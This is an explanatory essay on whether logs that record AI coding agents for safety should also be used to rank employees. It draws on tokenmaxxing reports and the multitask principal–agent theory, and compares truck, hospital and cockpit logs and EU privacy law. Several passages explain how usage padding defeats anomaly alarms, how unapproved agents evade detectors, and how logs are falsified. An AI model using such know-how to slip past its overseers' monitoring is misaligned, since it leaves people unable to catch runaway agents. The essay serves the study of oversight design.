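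Kainan and Hershman designed their proposed standard for oversight, but it has a similar imbalance. A record of finished work must include the owner, the start and end times and the result, while the reviewers, the guidelines in force and the task are optional. A company could fill in every required field and know how long Dana's work took, but not which policy allowed the deletion. However, some work has no reviewer to name, and the design would let a company hold back code if its record lacked a field that the company's own rules required. Kainan and Hershman have not reported on the design in use.

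Secondary use can also add a field that investigators want. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, compared the token use and code of 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes software development tools. They found that token counts are a poor measure of what engineers produce, and recommended that companies record which task each session served. If Dana's session carried the label "Swiss invoices charge VAT twice", an investigator could see that deleting stored invoices went well beyond fixing a tax rule. The label would also give her manager a more detailed record of her work.

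### Storage, sampling and retention

Counts take up much less storage than text. At roughly four characters per token, the 84,000 tokens in Dana's session would take up about a third of a megabyte, while the number 84,000 takes up a few bytes. An agent typically resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so a company that stored every request in full would store the same text over and over. At JetBrains, the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received, and agents made 3.1 million calls in six weeks.

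Logging software can save space by storing only what is new in each request, but someone has to build and maintain it. If the people who use the log every day only look at counts, they have little reason to pay for that work, and dropping the text is the easiest way to save money.

Sampling also works better for counting than for investigation. A company that keeps a random one in 20 sessions can multiply by 20 to get a good estimate of its monthly use. But if an investigator needs three related sessions and the software selects each one independently, the chance that all three were kept is one in 8,000.

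Reuse could also shorten retention, because employees who know that managers can read their prompts have a reason to demand that the company delete prompts quickly or never record them. Chappidi and colleagues' respondents mentioned privacy and consent more often than any other obstacle to automatic recording, although only ten people mentioned them. Elastic, for example, leaves prompts out of its log.

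### Work that moves to unapproved tools

An employee who dislikes being logged can use a tool the company doesn't record. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Free public tools were more common than tools the employer provided.

A lot of AI use already happens outside company logs, but these figures don't show that secondary use is the cause. Some employees probably had no good approved tool, and others may have wanted credit for work that AI did.

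Secondary use could even bring work back into the log. A company that praises its heaviest users gives Dana a reason to do everything through the approved agent, so that it counts toward her usage figures. If the company also reads her prompts, she has a reason to ask embarrassing questions elsewhere. She might then do routine work with the company's agent and use a personal account for the invoicing system, which she doesn't understand. Her usage figures would still be high, but the log would be missing the session that most needed review.

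A company can search for unapproved agents, but with limited success. Canale and Soulis tested their detector, which is designed to run hourly, on artificial agents on a single workstation. When an agent ran only intermittently, the detector found it in about one scan in three. Even a successful scan could show only that Dana had used an unapproved agent, not that the agent had deleted anything.

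### Why rewarding one task weakens another

Dana could also use the approved agent, tell no lies, and still supervise it less. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which deals with jobs where the employer can measure only some tasks.

Suppose Dana divides her effort between producing code, q, and checking what the agent wants to do, c. The company can count her code but can't tell how carefully she checks. Her reward is:

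reward = fixed salary + p × q

Here p is what she gains from each extra unit of effort on code, which could be money or a better rating. How tiring her effort is depends only on the total, q + c.

If p is zero, Dana gains nothing by favouring either task, so she may as well divide her time as the company asks. (Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus.) If p is even slightly above zero, each hour she moves from checking to code takes no extra effort and earns her p, so she keeps moving hours until she does no checking. A larger p would make her produce more code, but she would still do no checking.

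Holmström and Milgrom proved that in this extreme case, if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed salary with no bonus. Real employees are less extreme. Dana probably takes some pride in not destroying invoices and would be blamed if she did, so a small reward for code would draw away only some of her attention.

The company could reward checking as well, but it can measure only how long Dana waits before approving, and she can wait without reading. Holmström and Milgrom suggest another remedy, giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. Dana could earn a bonus for code while a colleague on a fixed salary approved the risky commands. This would protect the checking, but the agent would often have to wait for the colleague.

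Nothing in this model makes the log less accurate. It would correctly record that Dana approved a deletion after three seconds. But rewarding staff for output harms their supervision, so a company could pass every test of record integrity and still have made its agents less safe.

### How good the evidence of inflated token counts is

The best-documented response to secondary use is "tokenmaxxing", which means using as many tokens as possible, often to look productive. A Microsoft engineer admitted to The Pragmatic Engineer to doing this. The engineer asks AI questions that the documentation already answers, has it prototype features that nobody intends to build, and gives agents jobs that would be quicker to do by hand. The engineer does this to avoid being seen as someone who "uses too little AI", not to top Microsoft's leaderboard.

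An engineer at Salesforce told The Pragmatic Engineer that staff can look up what their colleagues spend, and that many work out the average and aim slightly above it. If enough people do that, the average keeps rising.

Munis (2026) reported that a Meta employee built a leaderboard that tracked the token use of more than 85,000 staff and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". According to The Decoder, some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Engineers at Meta told The Pragmatic Engineer that the people at the top produced throwaway work, which was painfully obvious from their prompts. If so, anyone who read the full trace could detect the padding, even though the token count rewarded it.

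The evidence from Amazon is mixed. In Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026), employees give second-hand accounts of what their colleagues were doing. But Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* quotes an employee who had gamed the ranking and called it "the most fun I've had at work". heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that Amazon abolished the ranking after inflated use raised the company's costs. Amazon says that employees built the ranking without formal approval, and that it monitors tokens to understand costs, not to judge performance.

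Amazon had reportedly told staff that the ranking would not affect their reviews. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, notes that several employees worried managers were watching it anyway. This is a problem for any company that relies on promising to limit what managers can see, because employees respond to what they think their managers can see.

Agarwal and colleagues call the reports of inflated use "anecdotal", which is fair because the witnesses are few and mostly anonymous. Much of the coverage repeats two reports, one in The Information about Meta and one in the Financial Times about Amazon, so there is less evidence than the number of articles suggests. No one has published an estimate of how many employees pad their figures or by how much.

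Large token counts don't prove padding either. JetBrains set its engineers no target for token use, yet their use varied widely. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the engineers' working weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, token use in a week at the 90th percentile was between 39 and 240 times that in a week at the 10th percentile. Some of the use may have come from engineers testing JetBrains' own AI products, but an employer who saw only the counts could easily mistake this variation for cheating.

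People at two companies have admitted to padding their own figures, and Amazon reportedly dropped its ranking because of padding. Some employees probably do this when they think someone is counting, but the evidence does not show that most do.

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) used a simulation to compare AI agents instructed to use as many tokens as possible with agents instructed to get correct results cheaply. The second group cost much less and did slightly better on tasks with verified results, which suggests that padding token use has little benefit. Because the agents were instructed to act this way, the simulation can't show how many people would do the same.

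Some companies have since started limiting AI use instead. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting employees' use by June 2026, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reports that Microsoft has introduced budget limits too. A limit removes the reason to pad usage, but Dana might instead tell the agent to skip some tests, or finish the job on a personal account when her budget runs out.

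According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Amazon's new guidance for engineers calls token counts a "deeply flawed" way to gauge productivity and says that finding AI unhelpful is "a finding, not a failing". But it also encourages managers to compare the heaviest and lightest users on their teams, so an engineer who has read both parts may still not want to be the lightest user.

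### An alarm that stops working

Padding can also distort the figures that safety staff use to decide what is normal. At a hypothetical company, the median session uses 200,000 tokens, and an alarm goes off at three times the median. An agent gets stuck in a loop and uses 900,000 tokens. The table shows what happens before and after a leaderboard encourages people to use more tokens.

| | Before the leaderboard | After the leaderboard |
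|---|---|---|
| Median session | 200,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens |
| Alarm level | 600,000 tokens | 1,500,000 tokens |
| Runaway session | 900,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
| Result | The alarm goes off | Nobody notices |

Every session in the log really happened and every count is correct, but the alarm no longer works.

To move the median this far, employees would have to add about 80 padded sessions of at least 500,000 tokens for every 100 genuine ones, assuming one genuine session in ten already used that many. A few employees could not do that, but they could easily defeat an alarm based on the average. If 100 genuine sessions average 200,000 tokens, five padded sessions of 6 million tokens each raise the average to about 476,000. An alarm set at three times the average would then trigger only above about 1.4 million tokens, so the runaway session would again go unnoticed.

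Normal use changes for innocent reasons too. At JetBrains, engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they worked with a new model. If the median session grew by that much, it would reach 290,000 tokens. The alarm level would then rise to 870,000, and the alarm would only just catch the runaway session. Heavy use is also common. The 90th percentile of JetBrains engineers' weekly token use was 5.3 times the median, so applying the same rule to weekly totals would flag more than one week in ten.

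The company could set the alarm level using figures from before the leaderboard, and change it only for a known reason, such as a new model. It could also compare Dana's use with her own past use. The software company Shopify does something like this. It cuts off an employee's access when their spending jumps within a day, and restores it if the employee confirms the jump was deliberate. Shopify's head of engineering told The Pragmatic Engineer that this had caught runaway agents and revealed faults in the company's systems.

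Shopify's experience supports sharing spending data, since data on named people helped to stop misbehaving agents. Padding can still make this data less useful, because an employee who wastes tokens every day makes a high total look normal for them. But Shopify has renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering also asks the biggest spenders what they are working on, which would make padding awkward to explain.

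### What the company gains from gaps

The company that owns the log has its own reasons to keep it complete or incomplete, whatever its employees do. Liability is the clearest reason to want gaps. If a customer sued over the missing invoices, a full log would show that the company let someone who had admitted not knowing the system approve deleting them in three seconds. Without that log, the customer would find it harder to prove carelessness. A leaked log could also embarrass the company or help its competitors, as several respondents to Chappidi and colleagues' survey feared. Of those surveyed, 16% said their organisation had to record information it would rather not.

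A company that wants gaps in its logs can create them without falsifying anything. It can leave a field switched off or delete prompts after a few days, and give privacy as the reason. That reason may be sincere, so it is hard for an outsider to judge the motive.

Billing gives a company the opposite incentive, but only for the records behind its bills. Suppose it charges customers $2 for each support request that its agent resolves, and the agent resolves 50,000 in a month. If the log loses 5% of them, the company can't justify $5,000 of its charges, so it will soon find the fault. The company might also be tempted to record too much, for instance by logging a request as resolved when the customer gave up.

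An insurer could reward completeness by paying claims only when the company can show who approved the action that caused the loss. If the insurer asked only whether logging was switched on, a log with very little detail would qualify. Customers can also demand audits, and 11% of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents had received queries or challenges about their records from outside their organisation. An audit works best when the customer chooses which sessions to inspect and gives no warning, since the people who changed their figures and then changed them back presumably knew when the auditors were coming.

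These incentives can conflict within one company. Managers who want to track productivity will keep counts for years, while lawyers who worry about liability may want to delete prompts within days.

AI developers have the same conflict over records of their own models, and two recently agreed to let outsiders see them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

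OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication, but apparently cannot impose one.

An evaluator who works inside a company makes gaps in the logs riskier for the company, because the evaluator may ask for a record and learn that it doesn't exist. The redaction rights weaken this pressure insofar as the company can use them to keep the gap out of the published report. A missing security log, for example, might well count as confidential. Evaluators could limit the problem by stating how much the company removed and whether it affected their conclusions. They still can't read what nobody recorded, and they won't see gaps in systems outside their scope.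 Both arrangements are too new for anyone to know whether they improve records, and an ordinary company such as Dana's employer has nothing like them.

### How to test the claim

A large company could settle much of this with an experiment that randomly assigns teams to two groups using the same agent and log. In one group, only safety staff could read the log. In the other, managers could also see each person's usage and approvals and consider them in reviews. Everyone would know which rules applied to them.

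Researchers would need measures that don't depend on the log, since the log is what they are testing. The best would be to have the agent ask each employee to approve a harmless command that looks dangerous. If employees in the second group refused it less often, secondary use would have weakened their checking. Researchers could also compare the provider's bill with the log to find missing sessions, survey employees anonymously about their use of personal accounts, and have reviewers judge whether each session had any purpose without knowing which group it came from.

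Suppose 60% of employees refuse the test command when only safety staff can read the log, and researchers want to be fairly sure of detecting a fall to 50%. If employees behaved independently, each group would need about 385 people. But teammates influence one another, so with teams of ten and a modest within-team correlation of 0.1, each group would need about 730 people, or 73 teams.

The experiment could cause employees in the second group to lose pay, an ethical problem that is hard to avoid. The company could promise that nobody would lose pay, but that would remove much of the fear whose effects the researchers want to measure.

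Amazon and Meta both took down leaderboards in spring 2026 and presumably still have the usage data, so they could check without an experiment whether pointless sessions became rarer. They could compare the same engineers before and after, as Agarwal and colleagues did from week to week. But spending limits and new models arrived at around the same time, and either could change how much people use agents. A company could separate the leaderboard's effect from these by closing it in one division a few months before another.

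## What happened when truck, hospital and cockpit logs were reused

Truck companies, hospitals and airlines reused their safety and security logs long before people supervised AI agents. Their experience is weaker evidence than an experiment on agents would be, because a driver's hours are much easier to record than a programmer's judgement. But it includes cases of staff being disciplined and records being falsified, as well as crash figures. Agent logs are too new for similar evidence to exist.

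### Legal limits on the truck driver's log

US rules limit most truck drivers to 11 hours of driving after 10 hours off duty, because tired drivers cause crashes. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. In 2012 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require electronic logging devices instead, and since 18 December 2017 nearly every long-haul truck has had to carry one. The device must record the driver's hours and the truck's location, detect when the truck is operating and resist tampering, according to the statute as reproduced by FindLaw.

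Congress also allowed the department to use the data only to enforce truck safety and related rules, and inspectors to use it only to check hours. An inspector who works out from the location record that a truck was speeding is therefore not supposed to act on it. When a group of independent drivers challenged the mandate in court, one judge raised the concern that officials would find other uses for the data. According to Overdrive's *Will enforcement use ELD data for purposes beyond hours of service?*, the government's lawyer pointed to a December 2015 policy that limited use of the data to checking hours and also covered state officers.

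Employers have much more freedom. They are mainly limited by a ban on using the devices to harass drivers, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the department's truck safety agency, defines harassment narrowly. Under the regulation, printed in FindLaw's *Harassment of drivers prohibited*, an employer harasses a driver by using information from the device in a way that it knew, or should have known, would make the driver break the hours rules or drive while ill or exhausted. The regulation also lets employers use the technology to monitor productivity, as long as they don't harass anyone.

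FMCSA's *What are the differences between harassment and coercion?* (2017) confirms that harassment requires an actual violation and a connection to the logging device. For example, it is harassment if a dispatcher sees on the device that a driver has 30 minutes of legal driving left and orders a delivery an hour away, and the driver obeys and goes over the limit. It is not harassment if the dispatcher uses the same data to rank the driver as the slowest in the fleet and the company cuts the driver's bonus. A separate, broader rule on coercion covers threats to withhold work or punish the driver.

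The device provides some of the protection. FMCSA's *How does the Electronic Logging Device (ELD) rule address harassment of drivers* (2017) mentions a mute function, so that messages don't wake a driver in the sleeping compartment, and limits on how far the driver or employer can edit the record. J. J. Keller (2024), a compliance firm, adds that an edit never changes the original entry, so an employer who presses a driver to "correct" a shift should leave evidence of it.

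### Karen Levy's research among truckers

Karen Levy, a lawyer and sociologist at Cornell University, has studied what employers do with the devices. She explained in Phenomenal World's *Cyborg Trucking* (2022) that she heard a radio programme about the digital enforcement of truckers' hours and went to a truck stop the same day to talk to drivers. Those conversations led to a dissertation and then a book, *Data Driven*.

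Levy, in *Labor Under Many Eyes*, compares the truck log mandate to an order that every worker get a phone that makes calls. Phones that do nothing else are nearly impossible to find, so in practice everyone would get a smartphone. Truck companies likewise often get the legally required log as part of a larger fleet management system. These systems may also record speed, fuel use and departures from the planned route, and some use cameras to monitor the driver's eyelids for signs of tiredness. Insurers and companies that sell parking spaces want the data too.

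Levy calls this "surveillance interoperability", meaning that government, employer and commercial monitoring support one another despite their different aims. Much of this monitoring goes beyond reusing the hours log, because the eyelid camera collects new data. The mandate required companies to buy a logging device, and adding sensors to it was then cheap. A company that installs an agent recorder on every laptop could find it just as cheap to add a keystroke counter.

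Truck logging data, which existed because Congress wanted drivers to rest, has also been used for other purposes. *Utilization of the American Truck Driver* (2020) describes how a team obtained six months of the raw data and used machine learning to look for ways management could "control and improve driver utilization".

Levy's book also reproduces messages from a dispatcher to a driver who was supposed to be asleep. According to Overdrive, the dispatcher used the company's fleet management system to ask why the driver wasn't back at work, sometimes sending messages only a minute apart. This would have been a good candidate for a harassment claim if the driver had responded by driving too early, but the claim would have been harder to make if the driver had stayed put and only lost sleep.

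Some of Levy's findings support sharing one record. Regulators knew that many companies would buy the fuller systems, and based some of their estimates of costs and benefits on them. Larger companies backed the mandate partly because they could get more out of the data than their small competitors could. Commercial value thus helped a safety log gain support, as advocates of "collect once, use many times" would expect.

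The monitoring harmed drivers, and Levy thinks it also made trucking less safe. Experienced drivers, who tend to have the best safety records, dislike the devices most, and some quit and are replaced by younger, less safe drivers. Interviews are a good way to discover such a mechanism, but they can't show how many drivers left because of the devices and how many over pay. Levy also cites an industry survey in which 78% of drivers said that after the mandate they felt more pressure to drive when they thought it better to stop, though she notes that the sample was not representative.

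She favors separating the legally required log from the rest of the system and deleting data sooner. Regulators discussed a limit like the first but did not adopt it.

### Fewer hours violations, more speeding

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, examined how the mandate affected drivers' behaviour. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, they used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to the start of September 2018. Their control group was eight of the largest companies, which had installed the devices years before the law required them. They compared these with smaller companies, most of which had probably waited for the deadline.

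At companies with a single truck, hours violations fell by 43% after the mandate. Violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, hard braking and following too closely, rose by 26%. Crashes at small companies did not fall and may have risen. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier MHL News article by the same researchers, gives simple before-and-after counts. These differ from the published estimates but show how the change varied with company size.

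| Change from 2017 to 2018 | Independent owner-operators | Companies with two to six trucks | Large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving violations per week | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |
| Crashes per week | +11.6% | Roughly the same pattern | Slight fall, possibly chance |

The likely reason is that most of these drivers are paid by how much they haul, so a strict limit on hours cuts their income unless they drive faster. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in an illegal 12-hour day at 60 miles an hour now has 11 hours and must average over 65 to cover the same distance. The device enforces the limit on hours but not the speed limit. Holmström and Milgrom's model of a worker with one measured and one unmeasured task predicts much the same behavior.

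This study is mostly about enforcement, so it is weak evidence against secondary use. A company with one truck usually has one driver, who is also the boss, so no manager was using the log to rank drivers. The mandate instead made it harder for drivers to fool inspectors. The timing fits this explanation. Independent owner-operators had an intentional hours violation in 10.6% of inspections before the mandate, 8.0% while enforcement was light, and 6.0% once the government began strict enforcement in April 2018. Unsafe driving also rose less at companies with two to six trucks, where a separate boss is more likely. It would probably have risen more there if bosses' use of the data had been the cause, though the two groups differ in other ways.

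Researchers could isolate the effect of employers reusing logs by comparing companies that bought only a logging device with similar companies that bought a full fleet management system. This comparison can't include the eight large companies because they already had their devices when the data began.

The crash result is also less certain than the result on violations. Scott and his co-authors allowed for changes in freight volume, the number of registered companies and the number of inspections, but their data end less than nine months after the mandate began, so they can't show whether drivers later settled down. Levy supports her doubts about the mandate by noting that truck-crash deaths later reached a thirty-year high, but this is weak evidence. Crashes involving large trucks kill roughly 5,000 Americans a year, so nobody could detect a drop of 26 deaths. Blaming the mandate for a rise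 would require ruling out many other causes.

The study's main warning applies to agents even before a manager opens the log. If a company starts enforcing a rule that Dana Ortiz must review every risky command, but still expects the same number of fixes, she may make up the time by skipping tests or accepting the agent's edits without reading them.

### Employers and device makers who falsified the log

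Early on 16 December 2022, a truck ran into the back of a slow-moving bus near Williamsburg, Virginia, killing three bus passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Rear-End Collision between Combination Vehicle and Medium-Size Bus* that the truck driver was too tired to react. His employer, Triton Logistics, had created fictitious drivers in its logging system. According to FreightWaves' *FMCSA told to strengthen ELD requirements*, drivers who reached their legal limit on driving hours phoned the company's hours-of-service department, which logged them in under another account so that they could keep driving.

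Triton's log could have recorded the correct time for every mile and still been false, because it attributed the driving to the wrong person. Agent logs can be falsified in the same way if staff share an account. The NTSB recommended that device makers keep a second log of who changed driver accounts and when.

Some device makers appear to have helped trucking companies falsify their logs. On 12 November 2026, FMCSA took 133 devices off its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports the agency's allegations that some providers let trucking companies call a support line to erase driving time and invent rest periods while the truck was moving, and that others uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. The agency also alleged that some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour,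 which made the driving time look shorter. A 520-mile trip takes eight hours at 65 miles an hour, but would appear to take four in a log that showed 130.

Makers of electronic logging devices (ELDs) certify their own products, which now looks like a serious mistake. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby group, wants independent certification. Fleets cited for tampering have a 56% higher crash rate, according to a forthcoming Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance report mentioned in FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026). The false logs may not explain the whole difference, since a company that cheats on hours may well neglect its brakes too.

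The companies were trying to get round the limit on hours that the log was originally meant to enforce, so secondary use did not cause this fraud. But the fraud does weaken the argument for sharing that commercial users will keep a record accurate because they depend on it. A trucking company needs to know where its trucks are, but it can keep accurate data for planning while showing inspectors a false log. Levy told Phenomenal World that companies sometimes encourage drivers to break the rules because they want the goods to move quickly. An employer with a good usage dashboard could likewise give an auditor an edited extract of the oversight log, which is a reason to deposit the log's fingerprints with an outsider.

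### How hospitals came to measure doctors' time

Rules under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, require hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold patients' electronic records. These logs let a hospital find out if a nurse looks up a famous patient or a former husband. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* explains that the software automatically logs who viewed which patient's record, when, and what they did, and that hospitals have historically used this log to investigate security breaches.

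Researchers realised that the logs of electronic health records could also show how clinicians spend their day. In *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022) found 102 articles published between July 2019 and December 2021 that used the logs to measure how people use the records. Forty relied on measures supplied by the software's makers, and most of the others relied on measures the researchers worked out themselves.

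Researchers need some judgement to work out durations, because the log records events rather than durations. In this invented example, a doctor finishes a note at home in the evening.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:02 | Opens a patient's record |
| 18:03 | Starts a note |
| 18:05 | Saves the note |
| 18:25 | Orders a blood test for the same patient |

The doctor may have spent the 20 minutes before the blood test reading old results on the screen or cooking dinner, and the log, though accurate, doesn't show which. Researchers usually handle this with a cut-off. If they assume that anyone inactive for more than five minutes has stopped working, they count 3 minutes of work. With a 30-minute cut-off, they count 23 minutes from the same log.

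To choose a cut-off, someone has to watch doctors at work and compare the observed times with the log. Observers can do this in a clinic but not easily in a doctor's home at night, so the hours that matter most to a study of overwork are the hardest to check. A cut-off that works in the clinic may fail at home, where doctors are interrupted more often.

A ready-made measure from the software company saves researchers this work and lets them compare hospitals that use the same product. But the company then chooses the cut-off, and a hospital needs the formula to check the figure. Employers who use an agent maker's "active time" metric have the same problem, because they can read a number for Dana every week without knowing whether it includes the minute she spent thinking about the tax rules.

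The volume of research also doesn't show that the logs themselves got better. A new measure can make a log much more useful without changing any of its entries. Research would improve the log if it led software makers to record something they had left out, such as whether the window was still in front of the user during a long gap. More articles could equally mean that researchers have become better at working with the gaps. Comparing the events a system recorded before researchers took an interest with those it records now would settle the question.

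On the other hand, research use gives clinicians little reason to interfere with the original record. A doctor has to open a patient's file to treat the patient, and the software records this however the entry is later used, so the privacy office can still see who looked. Durations are easier to distort. If a hospital started paying doctors by logged time, they could leave a file open and click on it every four minutes. In Dana's log, the length of her wait before approving a command is likewise easier to distort than the record of which file the agent opened.

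The hospital case is the mildest of the three. Studies showing that doctors spend too many evenings on paperwork are usually meant to help the doctors, and they can publish averages without names. The case is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a manager uses a log to set someone's pay.

### Flight recorders and voluntary reports

Airliners carry recorders so that investigators can find the cause of a crash. In flight data monitoring, airlines also copy data from ordinary flights and use software to search it for events such as a steep descent or a landing approach that was too fast. If many crews come in too fast at the same runway, the airline can change the procedure before an accident happens. This is a second use of crash-recording technology, but its purpose is still safety.

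The same data could embarrass individual pilots, so several rules limit its use. Under a US regulation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will not use data from an approved monitoring programme to penalise an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Like the limits on truck data, this restricts the government more than the employer, so airlines and pilots' unions make their own agreements to restrict employers. Typically, only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot the union has chosen, can link a flight to its crew. The gatekeeper contacts the crew privately if the analysts have questions.

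International standards go further for reports that staff volunteer. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, tells its member countries to use such reports only for safety and to keep them out of disciplinary and court proceedings, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Countries have to write this rule into their own law for it to have effect. The rule is close to the strict ban on reuse that some people want for agent logs.

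Voluntary reports matter because a recorder can show that a crew landed too fast but not that the captain misheard the controller. The American scheme for collecting them, the Aviation Safety Action Program, encourages staff to report safety concerns by guaranteeing them limited immunity from discipline, according to AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010). A committee with members from the FAA, the airline and the union reviews the reports. Any of the three can end the arrangement by refusing to take part, according to Levin's *Three airlines drop self-reporting safety program* (USA Today, 2008).

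Delta halted its pilots' programme in November 2006 after disagreements with their union. American Airlines' programme, which other airlines had copied, expired in October 2008 after 14 years. NBC DFW reports that the union accused American of using the programme to discipline captains for accidental lapses. By the end of 2008, Comair, a regional airline that Delta owned, had also dropped its pilots' programme.

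The argument at American was mainly about who would decide when to punish people, rather than whether to punish them at all. According to *Much-lauded American Airlines safety program likely ends next month*, managers said the programme worked well and offered to drop discipline for any lapse that wasn't reckless. The union replied that it would not accept "any process that labels our pilots as reckless". Both sides could support immunity for honest mistakes and still disagree about most of the difficult cases. A company that promises to use Dana's log against her only for "deliberate misuse" would sooner or later face the same question of who decides whether her three-second approval counts.

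More staff withdrew over the next few years. The union representing 530 Comair mechanics left the maintenance programme in 2010, and FlightGlobal reports that the union accused the airline of disciplining members who filed reports. Pilots at the small airline USA3000 said they withdrew because managers were using reports against them, according to Aviation Week's *USA3000 Pilots Withdraw From Aviation Safety Action Program*.

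In April 2011, Air Wisconsin's pilots also left their reporting programme. A crew had accidentally entered restricted airspace over Washington after taking off from Reagan National Airport, and the first officer then lost their job in what the union called a forced resignation. AIN's *Air Wisconsin Pilots Opt Out of Asap* (2011) reports that, according to union leaders, the airline had not explained why. The airline may have acted on something other than a report, since air traffic controllers could presumably see the plane on radar. The pilots still withdrew, so one unexplained case was enough to damage confidence in the programme.

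These cases are the best evidence that punishment, or the expectation of it, can deprive a safety system of information. But most of the claims come from unions, which may threaten to leave a safety programme because members are frightened or because the threat is useful in bargaining. At American, the breakdown came during contract negotiations, as Flight Safety Foundation (2008) complained when it criticised both sides. A union's decision to withdraw also doesn't show how many pilots would have stopped reporting. American promised a confidential hotline in place of the programme, and pilots could still send reports to a national system run by NASA, so some of the information was probably still reported.

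### Control, punishment and the power to alter the record

Dana's log resembles the truck, hospital and cockpit logs in some ways, so it helps to compare who held each of them and what the people recorded in them could do.

| Record | Who controls it | Can it lead to punishment? | Can the people recorded change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck hours log | The employer, using a device maker's system; inspectors can read it | Yes, by inspectors for hours violations and by employers for low productivity | They can make limited edits; some employers and makers have falsified it |
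| Hospital access log | The hospital | Yes, for opening files without a good reason | They can't edit entries but can influence measured time |
| Flight data | The airline, often with a gatekeeper who holds the names | Rarely, under US rules and union agreements | No |
| Voluntary safety report | The airline, union and regulator jointly | In principle only for serious misconduct; unions say airlines went further | They write it, and can decide not to |
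| Dana's agent log | Her employer | Yes, unless the employer or the law limits it | She can't edit entries but chooses what to type and when to use the agent |

Disciplining people over what the records showed did the clearest damage where they could withhold the information altogether. A pilot can keep quiet about a misheard instruction but can't stop the recorder from storing the plane's speed. Dana's log contains both kinds of record. The deletion command is like the flight data, because she can't keep it out of the log if she uses the agent. "I don't know this module" is more like a voluntary report, because she could easily have left it out.

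A company could therefore protect the two parts of the log differently. It could treat what employees type as airlines treat safety reports: managers wouldn't see it, except in rare cases approved by a committee. Commands and approvals could have weaker protection, because frightened employees can't keep them out of the log so easily. The division isn't perfect. If an employee asked the agent a string of basic questions about a module, the list of files it opened would also reveal that she doesn't know the module, even if nobody read her questions.

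The people in these records also had very different bargaining power. Pilots could take their reports elsewhere, and airlines and the FAA wanted those reports, so a complaint about one dismissal could halt a programme. Truckers couldn't withdraw because the law required the device, and Levy told Phenomenal World that it is hard to find a long-haul driver who still belongs to a union. Most programmers in Dana's position have bargaining power closer to the truckers'. If her employer breaks a promise about the log, she can't opt out of the log and keep her job. If she started typing less, nobody would announce it, so the employer might never find out what it had lost.

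## What European privacy and labour law allows

In Europe, the law would give Dana Ortiz some protection beyond her employer's promises about the log. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, limits what employers may do with information about their staff, and national labour laws limit it further. The EU's AI Act will also require some AI systems to keep logs. The wording of these laws is settled, but no published European ruling appears to deal with the reuse of an agent's log, so applying them to Dana's case is partly inference.

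Suppose an employer tells staff that it records agent sessions for security. A year later, its human resources department wants to use the same log to rank programmers by token use, accepted code and approval speed.

### From security log to staff ranking

The GDPR covers any information about a person who can be identified, including a log that contains Dana's email address. If the company replaces the address with a code such as U-4821, the GDPR still covers the log as long as the company can match the code to her.

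Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5, the original purposes must be "specified, explicit and legitimate". A new purpose can still be compatible with them, and Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider but does not assign them weights. The table applies these factors to the ranking and, for comparison, to a finance team that wants to charge each department for its tokens.

| Point to consider | Charging departments | Ranking programmers |
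|---|---|---|
| Link between the old purpose and the new one | Fairly close, since both concern running the agents | Weak, since a security team looks for harmful actions and not for slow programmers |
| Context, including the relationship between the parties | Staff would expect the company to check its bill | Staff depend on the employer, which told them the log was for security |
| Nature of the data | Token counts | A year of activity linked to each person |
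| Consequences for the people concerned | Almost none | Lower pay, a missed promotion or dismissal |
| Safeguards | Totals without names | Few, because a ranking needs names |

Charging departments would probably pass the test, but the ranking probably wouldn't. The employer could argue that Dana should have expected the ranking because managers have always supervised work. That argument is weaker because the company gave her a narrower explanation when it switched the recorder on. Investigating the deleted invoices doesn't require the test, because security was the original purpose.

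An employer could avoid most of this by announcing both purposes from the start, because the ranking would then not be secondary use. Purpose limitation mainly protects employees from unexpected uses of their data, and a company that is open about its plans has to satisfy other rules instead.

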